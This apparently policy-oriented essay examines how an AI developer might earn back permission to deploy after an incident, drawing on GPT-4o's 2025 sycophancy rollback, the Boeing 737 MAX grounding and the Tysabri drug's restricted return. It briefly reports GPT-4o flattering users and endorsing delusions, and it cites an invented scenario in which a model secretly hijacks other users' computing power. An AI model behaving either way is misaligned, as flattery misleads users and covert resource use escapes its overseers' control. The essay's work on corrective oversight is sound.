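# How an AI developer should earn back permission to deploy after a serious incident

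## What it means to suspend an AI model and to bring it back

Suspending an AI model means taking it out of use, wholly or in part, without deciding to withdraw it permanently. Companies have done this to their own chatbots, road agencies to driverless cars, and courts to face-recognition systems. Some suspensions came after deaths, others after a feared misuse or a breach during a company's own testing. Somebody later has to decide whether the product may come back, in what form, and whose assurances to rely on.

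Far fewer rules govern the decision to bring a model back than the decision to suspend it. The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. None of the forty settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation is the usual contrast. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents, it set no date for the return. Airlines could fly the planes again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. The agency required proof that the danger had gone, but not a complete account of how it arose, so the return did not have to wait for the accident investigation to end.

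Press coverage of AI incidents is lopsided in the same way. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses reported in 6,893 incident entries into 32 types. These include restricting a feature and limiting access, but not restoring the product. The closest type is a broad heading for "Incident Response and Recovery". The data cover only what became public through the organisations themselves or through courts, regulators and journalists, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether reported restrictions took effect or worked.

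### Terms

Repairing a suspended product starts with finding the root cause, the fault without which the incident would not have happened. This is different from the event that triggered the incident. For example, a user's strange request may trigger a failure whose root cause is how the company trained the model, or a test it never ran. A corrective action changes the product, its safeguards or the organisation in order to remove the root cause.

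A staged return brings the product back in steps, each with wider use or fewer limits than the one before. To move from one step to the next, the developer must meet a set of conditions called a gate. Many of the limits are capability restrictions, which cap what the returned model may do, for whom, or with which tools. For example, a coding assistant might come back able to propose changes but not to run them. Outside sign-off is approval of the return by a body that the developer does not control.

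Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model while the developer repairs the current one. This is fairly simple for a chatbot but harder for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as code, files and a browser. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as a recovery procedure that operators should test in advance. They may need the old configuration, matching versions of the tools, and a snapshot of the agent's memory from before the update.

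Even then, some effects remain, because an agent may already have sent messages, placed orders or changed records. As Perez points out, halting the model does not halt instructions it has already issued. Suspending an agent therefore includes finding out what it did and undoing as much of that as possible.

### What loses permission, and who withdraws it

Permission to deploy can apply to one version of a model, one use of it, or the developer as a whole, and each requires different evidence. If the fault is in one version, tests of its replacement may be enough. If the problem is limited to one use, such as letting the model run code unsupervised, the model can stay available for everything else while the developer works on safeguards.

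A ban on a use can also cover more than one product. Under a 2024 court order obtained by the US Federal Trade Commission, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid may not use any facial recognition system in its shops for five years. When a developer has lost permission, a better model alone doesn't resolve the complaint. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and such a permit depends on trust in how a company tests and operates its cars as well as on their software.

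*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes certificates that computers can check, treats permission as a continuing state that an authority can suspend at any time. It gives four grounds for suspension: an incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a system that has changed beyond its approved scope, and a regulator's revision of the thresholds. A developer could lose permission on any of the last three grounds before anyone was harmed, and would then have to repair its evidence or its control over updates.

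Four parties can withdraw permission:

- The developer can, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because of racist and antisemitic output.
- A regulator can, as in the Pony.ai case.
- A government can act on security grounds, as the US government did in June 2026 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- A court can, as one in Brazil did in 2022 when it halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

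Perez gives a rough idea of how often each of them acts. In 972 of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, private bodies such as the developer made the decision 76 times, agencies and other executive authorities 58 times, and courts 41 times. Platform and cloud companies cut off another 34 systems, and built-in technical cut-offs stopped the remaining 32. Two language models did the first round of coding and agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, so comparisons between neighbouring categories deserve little weight. The large share of private decisions still matters, because a developer that suspends its own model can usually also end the suspension by itself.

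### An early framework for corrections

The idea of planning for all this in advance goes back at least to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report starts from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers and that others appear only later, for instance when users connect a model to new tools. Developers therefore need ways to limit a model that is already in service. Shutting it down is the bluntest of the five kinds of correction the report describes.

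| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular users; keeping access only for an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Capping prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering dangerous outputs; limiting how far the model acts alone |
| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting off tools such as web browsing |
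| Shutdown | Pulling the model from the market; powering off its servers; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these. It might keep a hospital on the approved list while everyone else loses access, or filter answers about biology and leave the rest of the model unchanged. All of this requires the developer to control access, so the framework does not cover models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

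O'Brien and colleagues then set out four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting, decides who has the authority to do so, and arranges fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service. In monitoring and analysis, it watches the deployed model and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the harm, alerts the authorities and starts work on the underlying fault. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the fault, restores the service and reviews what it missed.

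O'Brien and colleagues give less detail about the last stage, bringing a model back. They want a process for authorising redeployment, with extensive testing that "ideally" involves outside auditors and red teams, which are testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. For a model demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure, they ask for "an extremely high bar", but they do not say how high that is, which tests would show that a model had cleared it, or who decides. The independent review in the table's last row is optional for the developer, and they specify no reviewer or criteria for it. Their report's fullest description of a return is in a footnote about vaccine trials. When a Covid-19 trial paused after a participant fell ill, a safety board investigated and recommended a restart, a continued stop, or a slow start with more testing. Regulators then accepted the recommendation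 or asked for more information. The footnote uses this staged return with outside sign-off to illustrate shared authority over stopping, and the framework for AI does not adopt the procedure.

If a developer has promised its customers a minimum of uptime, every day of suspension adds to the pressure to restore a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues advise writing exceptions into the contract beforehand. Rolling back to an older version is safe only if that version lacks the fault. In one of their invented scenarios, a model secretly hijacks computing power from other users' requests, and the company refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether those models would do the same.

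### Criteria for redeployment

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes slightly further by calling for a written standard for redeployment. *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies NIST's AI risk framework, advises organisations that deactivate a system to preserve the evidence, analyse the root causes, and "establish criteria for redeploying updated system components". Components that cannot meet the criteria should stay out of service for good.

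Beyond a general reference to trustworthiness, NIST leaves each organisation to decide what belongs in the standard. The playbook names no approver and no stages, and the root-cause analysis it recommends is internal. It also gives no deadline for writing the criteria. This seems to me the most serious omission for an outsider judging a return, because a company that drafts the criteria after the repair already knows what results its model can achieve and can set the bar just below them. The playbook is voluntary. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and is revising the framework behind it.

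*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a more exact rule for a model that has outgrown its safeguards and caused losses. The operator must halt the model, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and keep it out of service until someone has validated the safeguards against its "demonstrated capability level". This is a good standard because it is based on what the model has done rather than what its developer predicted. The rule does not specify who should validate the safeguards. Common practice has not filled the gap since 2023 either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists standard playbooks for AI incidents and tools for rolling back to known safe versions among the things the field needs to build.

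### A rollback in practice: GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known rollback of a chatbot followed complaints about its manner, not a death or a security breach. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

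By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, gives the company's early assessment of the causes. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check.

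The failure of the release process is easier to establish. Automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and relied on the good results. Afterwards it added such a test and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

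These corrective actions target the organisation more than the model, and they seem well matched to what went wrong. But OpenAI chose them, and only OpenAI would judge whether it had carried them out. The episode is also an easy case in two ways. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so with hundreds of millions of people using the model, the fault came to light within days. Users would not have found a failure so quickly if only a rare request triggered it. OpenAI could also restore good service before it fully understood the bad update, because it went back to a version that people had already been using. A developer without a safe earlier version has to repair the model first and then persuade others that the repair holds.

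### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule for bringing a model back can fail by letting a dangerous one return or by keeping a useful one suspended. Long suspensions harm people too, though less obviously than a bad return does. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model, and that in certain industries this could lead to deaths.

Oil drilling offers an example of a suspension whose effects have been measured. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order, objecting that the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the department issued another order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and by one estimate that Perez cites, deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent. Two drilling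 companies later went bankrupt, and some of these effects outlasted the halt.

With chatbots, the loss is partly personal. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for a total of 641 days, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned under the name Keep4o, describes at least two major disputes over access to it. This was the model whose flattery had forced the rollback. Users' demand for a product's return is evidence that they lose something when it is suspended, but it doesn't show that the product is safe.

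Roughly, returning the model now makes sense only if *p* × *H* is smaller than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the fault survived the repair, *H* is the harm it would then do over the next month, and *B* is the benefit users would lose by waiting that month. Nobody knows these numbers precisely after a serious incident, and *p* is usually the one in dispute. A staged return helps because it makes *H* small at the start, while the first stage produces evidence about *p*.

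How much a limited release reduces risk depends on the kind of harm. Excessive flattery does damage roughly in proportion to the number of people exposed, so releasing the model to one user in a hundred removes most of the risk. But a single user with help designing a pathogen could do enormous damage, and a determined one will look for a way into the small group. Protection against that danger has to come mostly from checks on who gets access and limits on what the model will answer.

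## The Boeing 737 MAX: grounding, redesign and the limits placed on Boeing afterwards

The Boeing 737 MAX lost permission to fly after two crashes that killed 346 people, and regained it in the United States twenty months later. The regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controlled the return and published much of its reasoning, so the case shows in detail what a demanding return involves. In January 2024, just over three years after the airliner returned to service, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA had to decide how far it could trust Boeing.

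### Two crashes and one faulty signal

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Data from both flight recorders indicated that the same software was involved, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a notice to its inspectors. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew could lose control.

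Boeing used MCAS to meet a handling rule. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that the control column must become harder to pull as the angle of attack rises. The MCAS software was meant to supply the extra resistance at steep angles that the aircraft should never reach in normal flight, but it helped to bring down two aircraft shortly after take-off.

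In late 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. The MAX kept flying with the same software, and the second crash followed within months. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, when there were signs that the two crashes had a shared cause.

### Reviews, tests and public comment

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), early work by the FAA, Boeing, foreign regulators and several review panels identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. One panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how the FAA had come to certify the flight control system and reported in October 2019. Its chairman was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine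 foreign aviation authorities, including China's.

The Technical Advisory Board examined the repair. Its members were specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and a federal transport research centre, and FAA staff who had not worked on the original certification. The board reviewed every change Boeing proposed and could mark findings to be resolved before the aircraft returned to service. The FAA said it resolved all of these to the board's satisfaction. The board was independent of Boeing but less so of the FAA, which had commissioned it and supplied some of its members.

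Boeing's redesign used both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once, so that each could check the other. In December 2019, crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilot workload. The FAA audited Boeing's software development in June 2020 and again in September. The FAA and Boeing carried out the certification flights in the week of 29 June, and tests of how the software behaved during failures ran until August.

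On 6 August 2020 the FAA published the proposed fix for comment and received about 230 submissions by the September deadline. The agency was still checking the design while comments were open. It completed the failure tests a week after publishing the proposal and the software audit a week before comments closed, so commenters were judging a design and a summary of the evidence so far.

In September the FAA and the regulators of Europe, Canada and Brazil tested the new procedures and training on airline pilots with varied experience, including one with few flying hours. They concluded that every airline pilot flying a MAX needed special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, took the training himself and flew the aircraft for two hours. This may have reassured passengers, but one flight provides little evidence about a fault that depends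 on a rare sensor failure.

The FAA approved the new design on 17 November 2020. The next day it issued the final directive and the training requirements and signed the order ending the grounding, while Ethiopia was still investigating the second crash. As with the Boeing 787 in 2013, the FAA did not wait for a complete account of the accident, but this time it had identified a cause common to both crashes and a repair that addressed it.

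### What each aircraft needed

Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02 set out the work that airlines had to do on every existing US-registered MAX before it carried passengers.

| Requirement | Purpose | FAA's cost estimate per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| New flight control software | Prevent one bad sensor from causing repeated nose-down commands | $85 |
| New display software | Warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree | $85 |
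| Revised flight manual | Give crews new and rewritten checklists for sensor and stabiliser faults | $85 |
| Rerouted stabiliser wiring | Separate wires to meet a safety standard | Up to $10,505 |
| Sensor system test | Check the angle-of-attack sensors on that aircraft | $850 |
| Readiness flight | Fly at 20,000 feet or higher with the flaps up, before any other flight | None given |

The new software takes readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the pilots see a warning. MCAS can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack. Boeing also limited how far it can move the stabiliser, so that the pilot can always control the nose with the column alone. Under the old design, the crew had to quickly counter MCAS with electrical switches or disable it.

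I think the limit on movement is the most instructive part of the repair. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, and the limit ensures that if one still happens, pilots can overcome it with an ordinary pull on the column. An AI developer can similarly train an agent to avoid a harmful action and also restrict the tools it would need to carry it out.

Two of the changes correct faults found during the review. Boeing reassessed the stabiliser controls and found that some wires ran too close together to meet the rules. One commenter objected that separating them would not prevent the repeated commands seen in the crashes, but the FAA required the work anyway. The other change restores the warning about disagreeing sensors, which was in the design the FAA originally certified but which Boeing had left out by mistake.

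The repair was cheap to install. The FAA estimated that parts and labour would cost less than $12,000 an aircraft, excluding the readiness flight, and that the new flight control software would take an hour to load. Most of the twenty-month grounding was spent designing the changes and verifying them. Repairing an AI model is likely to be similar, because a developer can install a repaired version in minutes but may need months to show that the repair works.

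### From lifting the order to flying again

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) allowed flights "only upon satisfaction of applicable requirements for return to service", so signing the order did not by itself clear any aircraft to fly. The requirements covered individual aircraft and airlines as well as the design.

FAA inspectors were to audit each US airline's preparations before its first readiness flight. They checked how mechanics had brought the aircraft out of storage, whether the new software was in place, and whether routine maintenance was up to date. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme.

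The FAA began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself, and its inspectors reviewed every one of these aircraft in person. The certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and Boeing staff had previously issued it on the FAA's behalf.

When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, every user can receive the same repaired version at once, so there is no close equivalent of the individual aircraft. A business that has connected the model to its own tools and data is the equivalent of an airline. Its settings can make a sound repair unsafe, so a return to deployment may need conditions for customers too.

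Once an aircraft and its airline had met the conditions, that aircraft could carry passengers normally. Some commenters suggested restricting flights over water, but the FAA set the idea aside as unrelated to the fix. The fleet returned to service gradually because the work took time, but there was no trial period with fewer passengers or easier routes. The FAA relied on the evidence it had gathered before the return and closer surveillance afterwards.

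### Europe and China decide for themselves

The FAA's decision covered only the 72 aircraft on the US register, out of 390 worldwide, according to the agency's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). Airlines elsewhere had to wait for their own regulators, who could add requirements. The FAA warned that it would restrict access to US airspace for foreign aircraft whose home regulator did not require the new design or something at least as safe.

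The European Union Aviation Safety Agency cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. It accepted the same basic repair but added conditions. For example, it allowed crews to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landing approaches. China's regulator, which had grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, issued its own directive in December 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

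The European agency had taken part in the joint evaluation with airline pilots. The Chinese agency had experts on the panel that reviewed the original certification but did not take part in the evaluation, so it had less direct evidence. It's hard to tell how much of China's delay had technical causes, because trade relations with the United States were poor and the pandemic had cut air travel. Either way, other regulators no longer treated approval by the manufacturer's home regulator as sufficient.

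### Objections from families and other critics

Families of those who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, pilots' unions, passenger groups and foreign regulators took part in the public comment. The families wanted Boeing to remove MCAS altogether, and they and the British Airline Pilots Association argued for at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, while a third source would let it ignore the reading that didn't match the other two and keep working.

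The FAA answered that switching MCAS off for the rest of the flight was an acceptable response to a sensor failure, because flight tests had shown the aircraft to be stable without it. This is a good answer if the tests were sound.

Another dispute was over whether outsiders could check the tests. The families and others asked for the data behind the decision, including the safety analysis of MCAS and its fault trees, which trace how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. The FAA (2020) refused because Boeing had designated the material as proprietary and US law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. It added that disclosure could lead manufacturers to hand over only the minimum in future, which would make flying less safe. The agency had published a technical summary of nearly 100 pages, and it argued that the many highly technical comments showed the public had enough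 information.

That argument is only partly convincing. The comments show that outsiders understood the design and could criticise it. But nobody could use the summary to repeat the safety analysis or find a mistake in it, which is why the families had asked for the fault trees. AI developers are likely to face the same problem, and in their case publishing the details of a safeguard may also help people get around it.

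Another objection, from the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was that the cockpit changes should comply with current rules on crew alerts. The FAA held the MAX to the rules under which it had first certified the aircraft, some of which were older versions, but it required more of later models. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it required improvements to the alerting system, partly in response to a law that Congress had passed after the crashes.

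The critics also doubted the FAA's independence. The families asked for a new independent review board, and the agency replied that the Technical Advisory Board already was one. Someone asked to see internal objections from FAA employees, and the agency answered only that the rule represented its considered position. It declined to discuss comments about its own or Boeing's competence, ethics and motives, calling them unrelated to the fault. Mark reports in *FAA Administrator Gives the OK to Begin Flying Boeing's 737 Max* that Dickson expressed "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, while victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing.

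These comments led to only small changes in the directive, mostly corrections to two checklists and clearer wording. The FAA read its task narrowly, which was legally reasonable because an airworthiness directive exists to correct a specific unsafe condition. But that reading left no place in the procedure to consider whether Boeing could be relied on to build the repaired design correctly.

### The door plug

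On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, in flight after leaving Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. According to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025), the aircraft was new and the plug was missing four key bolts. MCAS was not involved, and this time the fault was in the factory's work rather than the design.

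The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. At first it expected inspections of four to eight hours each to be enough, and within two days it approved a method. Then it asked Boeing to revise the instructions, and on 12 January it said it needed more data before approving them (FAA, 2024). Airlines inspected 40 of the grounded aircraft, and the FAA used the results to judge whether the procedure was thorough enough for the rest.

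A board of safety experts examined the final version, and the FAA (2024) approved it on 24 January, 18 days after the grounding. Mechanics had to inspect specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, check the plugs on both sides and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners, and correct any damage. An aircraft that passed could fly again.

The aircraft could be released this quickly because each one only had to match a design that the FAA already considered safe, and a mechanic can see whether a bolt is there. But an inspection could not reveal why an aircraft had left the factory without its bolts, or whether the next one would have them. The FAA therefore dealt with Boeing separately. In the same announcement that released the aircraft, it refused to let Boeing increase MAX production until the company had resolved its quality problems.

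The FAA could judge the repaired aircraft on facts about its condition at the time, but to trust Boeing it needed a record of how the company worked, long enough to suggest that good results would continue once inspectors were no longer watching. An AI developer that returns with a repaired model after an incident may have supplied the first kind of evidence and very little of the second.

### The production cap

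The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and found failures to comply with rules on manufacturing processes, parts handling, and product control. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency then gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan that addressed both the audit and an outside panel's report on Boeing's safety culture. The panel had interviewed more than 250 people.

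Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. It promised clearer work instructions, more training, closer supervision of suppliers and more internal audits, and had to explain how it would measure whether these worked. Boeing would track six measures, including hours of rework, parts shortages, and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. The FAA also required the company to have a safety management system, a formal method for finding and controlling hazards.

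Boeing's plan was not enough to lift the cap. In *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, Whitaker called the plan "the beginning of the next chapter" and said the cap would stay until the FAA was satisfied. Senior FAA officials met Boeing every week to go over its performance figures and held a broader review every month.

The FAA first raised the cap in October 2025, 21 months after it began. The limit rose to 42 planes a month after inspectors had extensively reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). According to Newsday, Boeing said it had used safety guidelines and performance goals agreed with the agency. In May 2026 the FAA approved 47 a month. AviationPros reported that Boeing had first tested its production system at that rate and then gone through a final "capstone review" with the agency.

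The 47-a-month limit was still in force in late November 2026. Boeing has found the rate hard to sustain, partly because wing production has lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The company wants to reach 52 a month in 2027. The FAA has also added a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. The agency must still finish an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

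Boeing as a company is returning in stages, and each stage is a higher production rate. Each increase tests whether the factory can keep its standards under a little more pressure, and Boeing has a strong commercial reason to pass. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expects increases of about five aircraft, roughly six months apart, which leaves time to see whether quality holds before the next one.

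The gates are harder for outsiders to judge than the stages. The public statements about the two increases mention reviews and agreed goals, but not the figures Boeing had to reach. If Boeing had cut corners because of the wing shortage, the published rate would not have shown it. A cap on an AI company's users or on its agents' running time would have the same weakness unless the company or its regulator also published the thresholds for raising the cap.

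### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

Certification was the area where Boeing took longest to regain trust. The FAA lets approved companies do some of its work through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, a separate unit of employees represents the agency and can issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA withdrew that power for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

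Withdrawing Boeing's authority to issue the final certificates did not prevent the door-plug failure. The FAA was issuing the certificate for every new MAX when Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft, so the aircraft passed the agency's final check with the bolts missing. Cabin panels hide the bolts once the interior is finished, so a final inspection was unlikely to find them missing. Moving the final signature to the FAA removed a conflict of interest, but it gave the inspector no more information about how workers had assembled the aircraft.

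The FAA used a similar argument when it began to return this power to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends in quality, and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

Alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff, who should have reported fewer problems if they were more lenient. The findings were comparable over eight months, according to the FAA (2026), and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had held it for the MAX for more than six years.

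Few returns of permission produce such direct evidence of whether a company can check itself, but the evidence has limits. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing results, so they had strong reason to be strict. The two groups would also have reported similar findings if both had missed the same hidden defects, as the FAA's own inspectors had with the door plug. The agency's announcement gives no counts and doesn't explain what it regarded as comparable.

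The FAA partly guarded against these weaknesses by continuing its own inspections and audits after July 2026. An AI regulator could copy the method by having outside testers and a developer's own safety team take turns evaluating releases, ideally without telling the safety team which of its results the regulator would later check.

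## Tysabri and other drugs brought back under restrictions

Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, came back in 2006 unchanged, whereas Boeing had to change the 737 MAX before it could carry passengers again. The drug could still cause the brain infection that had led its manufacturer to withdraw it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected some patients to die from the infection. The agency judged the benefit worth that risk for certain patients if doctors closely monitored everyone who took the drug.

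### Three infections soon after approval

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab, which patients usually receive as an infusion every four weeks, keeps those cells out of the brain. Compared with a placebo, it reduced relapses by 68 per cent and the risk of worsening disability by 42 per cent over two years, according to *Choosing initial MS therapy*.

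Keeping immune cells out also seems to leave the brain less able to control the JC virus, which many people carry without symptoms. The virus can then cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an infection that destroys brain tissue and often kills or severely disables the patient. In 2006 doctors could do little except stop the drug as soon as possible.

The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, after an expedited review based on one-year results from two trials, as NEJM Clinician noted. About 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more, and nobody had reported a case of PML, according to Jones and Katz's account from the FDA's neurology division, *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if the drug caused PML in one of every 1,000 such patients, a group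 of 1,100 would have about a one-in-three chance of having no cases.

The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported the first cases within weeks of approval. Two patients in a long-term trial had taken natalizumab for more than two years with interferon beta-1a, another multiple sclerosis drug, and one of them died. A third patient, who had the bowel disorder Crohn's disease, died after eight doses. Biogen suspended all use of the drug on 28 February 2005, and the FDA halted the clinical trials.

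### Fifteen months to a restricted return

Biogen first had to find out whether there were more cases. It searched its trial database for any adverse event that might have been PML and tried to get more data, such as brain scans. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, this re-examination of the trial patients confirmed that there were no other cases. Although the drug was no safer, the FDA could now estimate its risk from the three known cases without fearing that it had missed many more.

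In February 2006 the FDA let a trial of Tysabri resume. In March its advisory committee on neurological drugs voted unanimously to let the drug return to the market because it worked so well against relapses. The committee also recommended compulsory registration of patients, regular follow-up, and a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Biogen submitted a plan for managing the risk, and the FDA approved the return on 5 June. Biogen had suspended sales itself, but it needed the FDA's approval to resume them.

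The drug returned in stages, first to patients in the resumed trial and about four months later to other patients. Those months could reveal practical problems but provided almost no evidence about an infection that had appeared in the multiple sclerosis patients only after two years.

Russell Katz, who directed the FDA's neurology division, put the risk at about one in 1,000 patients treated for up to two years, according to MDedge's *Tysabri Is Again Available*. Three cases at that rate imply roughly 3,000 patients. By a standard calculation, three cases in 3,000 patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 per 1,000. Katz said that little was known about the risk with longer treatment or in a larger population, and that doctors could not predict who would fall ill. He expected more cases, including deaths, even with the new controls.

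The FDA generally reserved natalizumab for people with relapsing multiple sclerosis who had responded poorly to other treatments or could not tolerate them. It also told doctors to prescribe the drug alone, because it did not know how other drugs that act on the immune system might change the risk. This second limit was partly a guess, because both infected multiple sclerosis patients had taken interferon but had also taken natalizumab for an unusually long time, and the FDA could not tell from two cases which of these mattered.

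### How TOUCH controls each infusion

The FDA and Biogen designed a programme called TOUCH to enforce these limits. Only enrolled doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres may handle the drug, and only enrolled patients may receive it. Each patient has a brain scan before the first infusion so that doctors can compare later scans with it, since the symptoms of PML can resemble those of multiple sclerosis.

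Before every infusion, the patient receives a guide to the risks and staff complete a checklist. If any answer suggests a problem, staff must withhold the drug until they have called the prescriber and obtained specific permission to give it. The centre returns the checklist to Biogen. If the checklist does not arrive, Biogen stops sending the drug for that patient, with some exceptions. Doctors examine the patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that. They must also renew the authorisation for treatment every six months.

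A worrying answer on the checklist is a re-suspension trigger, an event fixed in advance that takes a product back out of use, in this case for one person. Biogen's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026), written for doctors in Malta, requires them to stop the drug if a change in symptoms or on a scan needs investigation, and allows them to resume it only after confidently ruling out PML. Limiting an AI model to vetted users would copy the enrolment step but not these repeated checks.

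Biogen and its distributor, Elan, ran the programme and reported to the FDA, so the agency has depended on Biogen for much of its evidence. The FDA tries to manage this dependence through detailed reporting requirements, which it set out in a letter in August 2023. Biogen must report how many people received the drug without being enrolled, how many infusions went ahead without a doctor's authorisation, and how many patients it lost track of after they stopped treatment. It must also list its planned and completed audits and any clinics or prescribers it removed. These figures can reveal a failing safeguard before anyone becomes infected.

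The FDA also loosened the programme in 2023 by allowing infusions at home. The August letter requires Biogen to count missed authorisations at home separately from those in clinics, which lets the agency check whether this change has weakened the controls.

### The infections that followed

In August 2008, two years after Tysabri's return, the FDA announced the first new cases of PML. *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information* reported that two patients in Europe had developed it while taking natalizumab alone. About 39,000 people worldwide had received the drug by then. The FDA still thought that not combining it with other drugs might lower the risk of PML, but this restriction clearly did not eliminate the risk.

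Confirmed cases reached 42 by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. The 2015 count was about 4 per 1,000 patients, four times the figure Katz had given. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports a worldwide rate of 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024.

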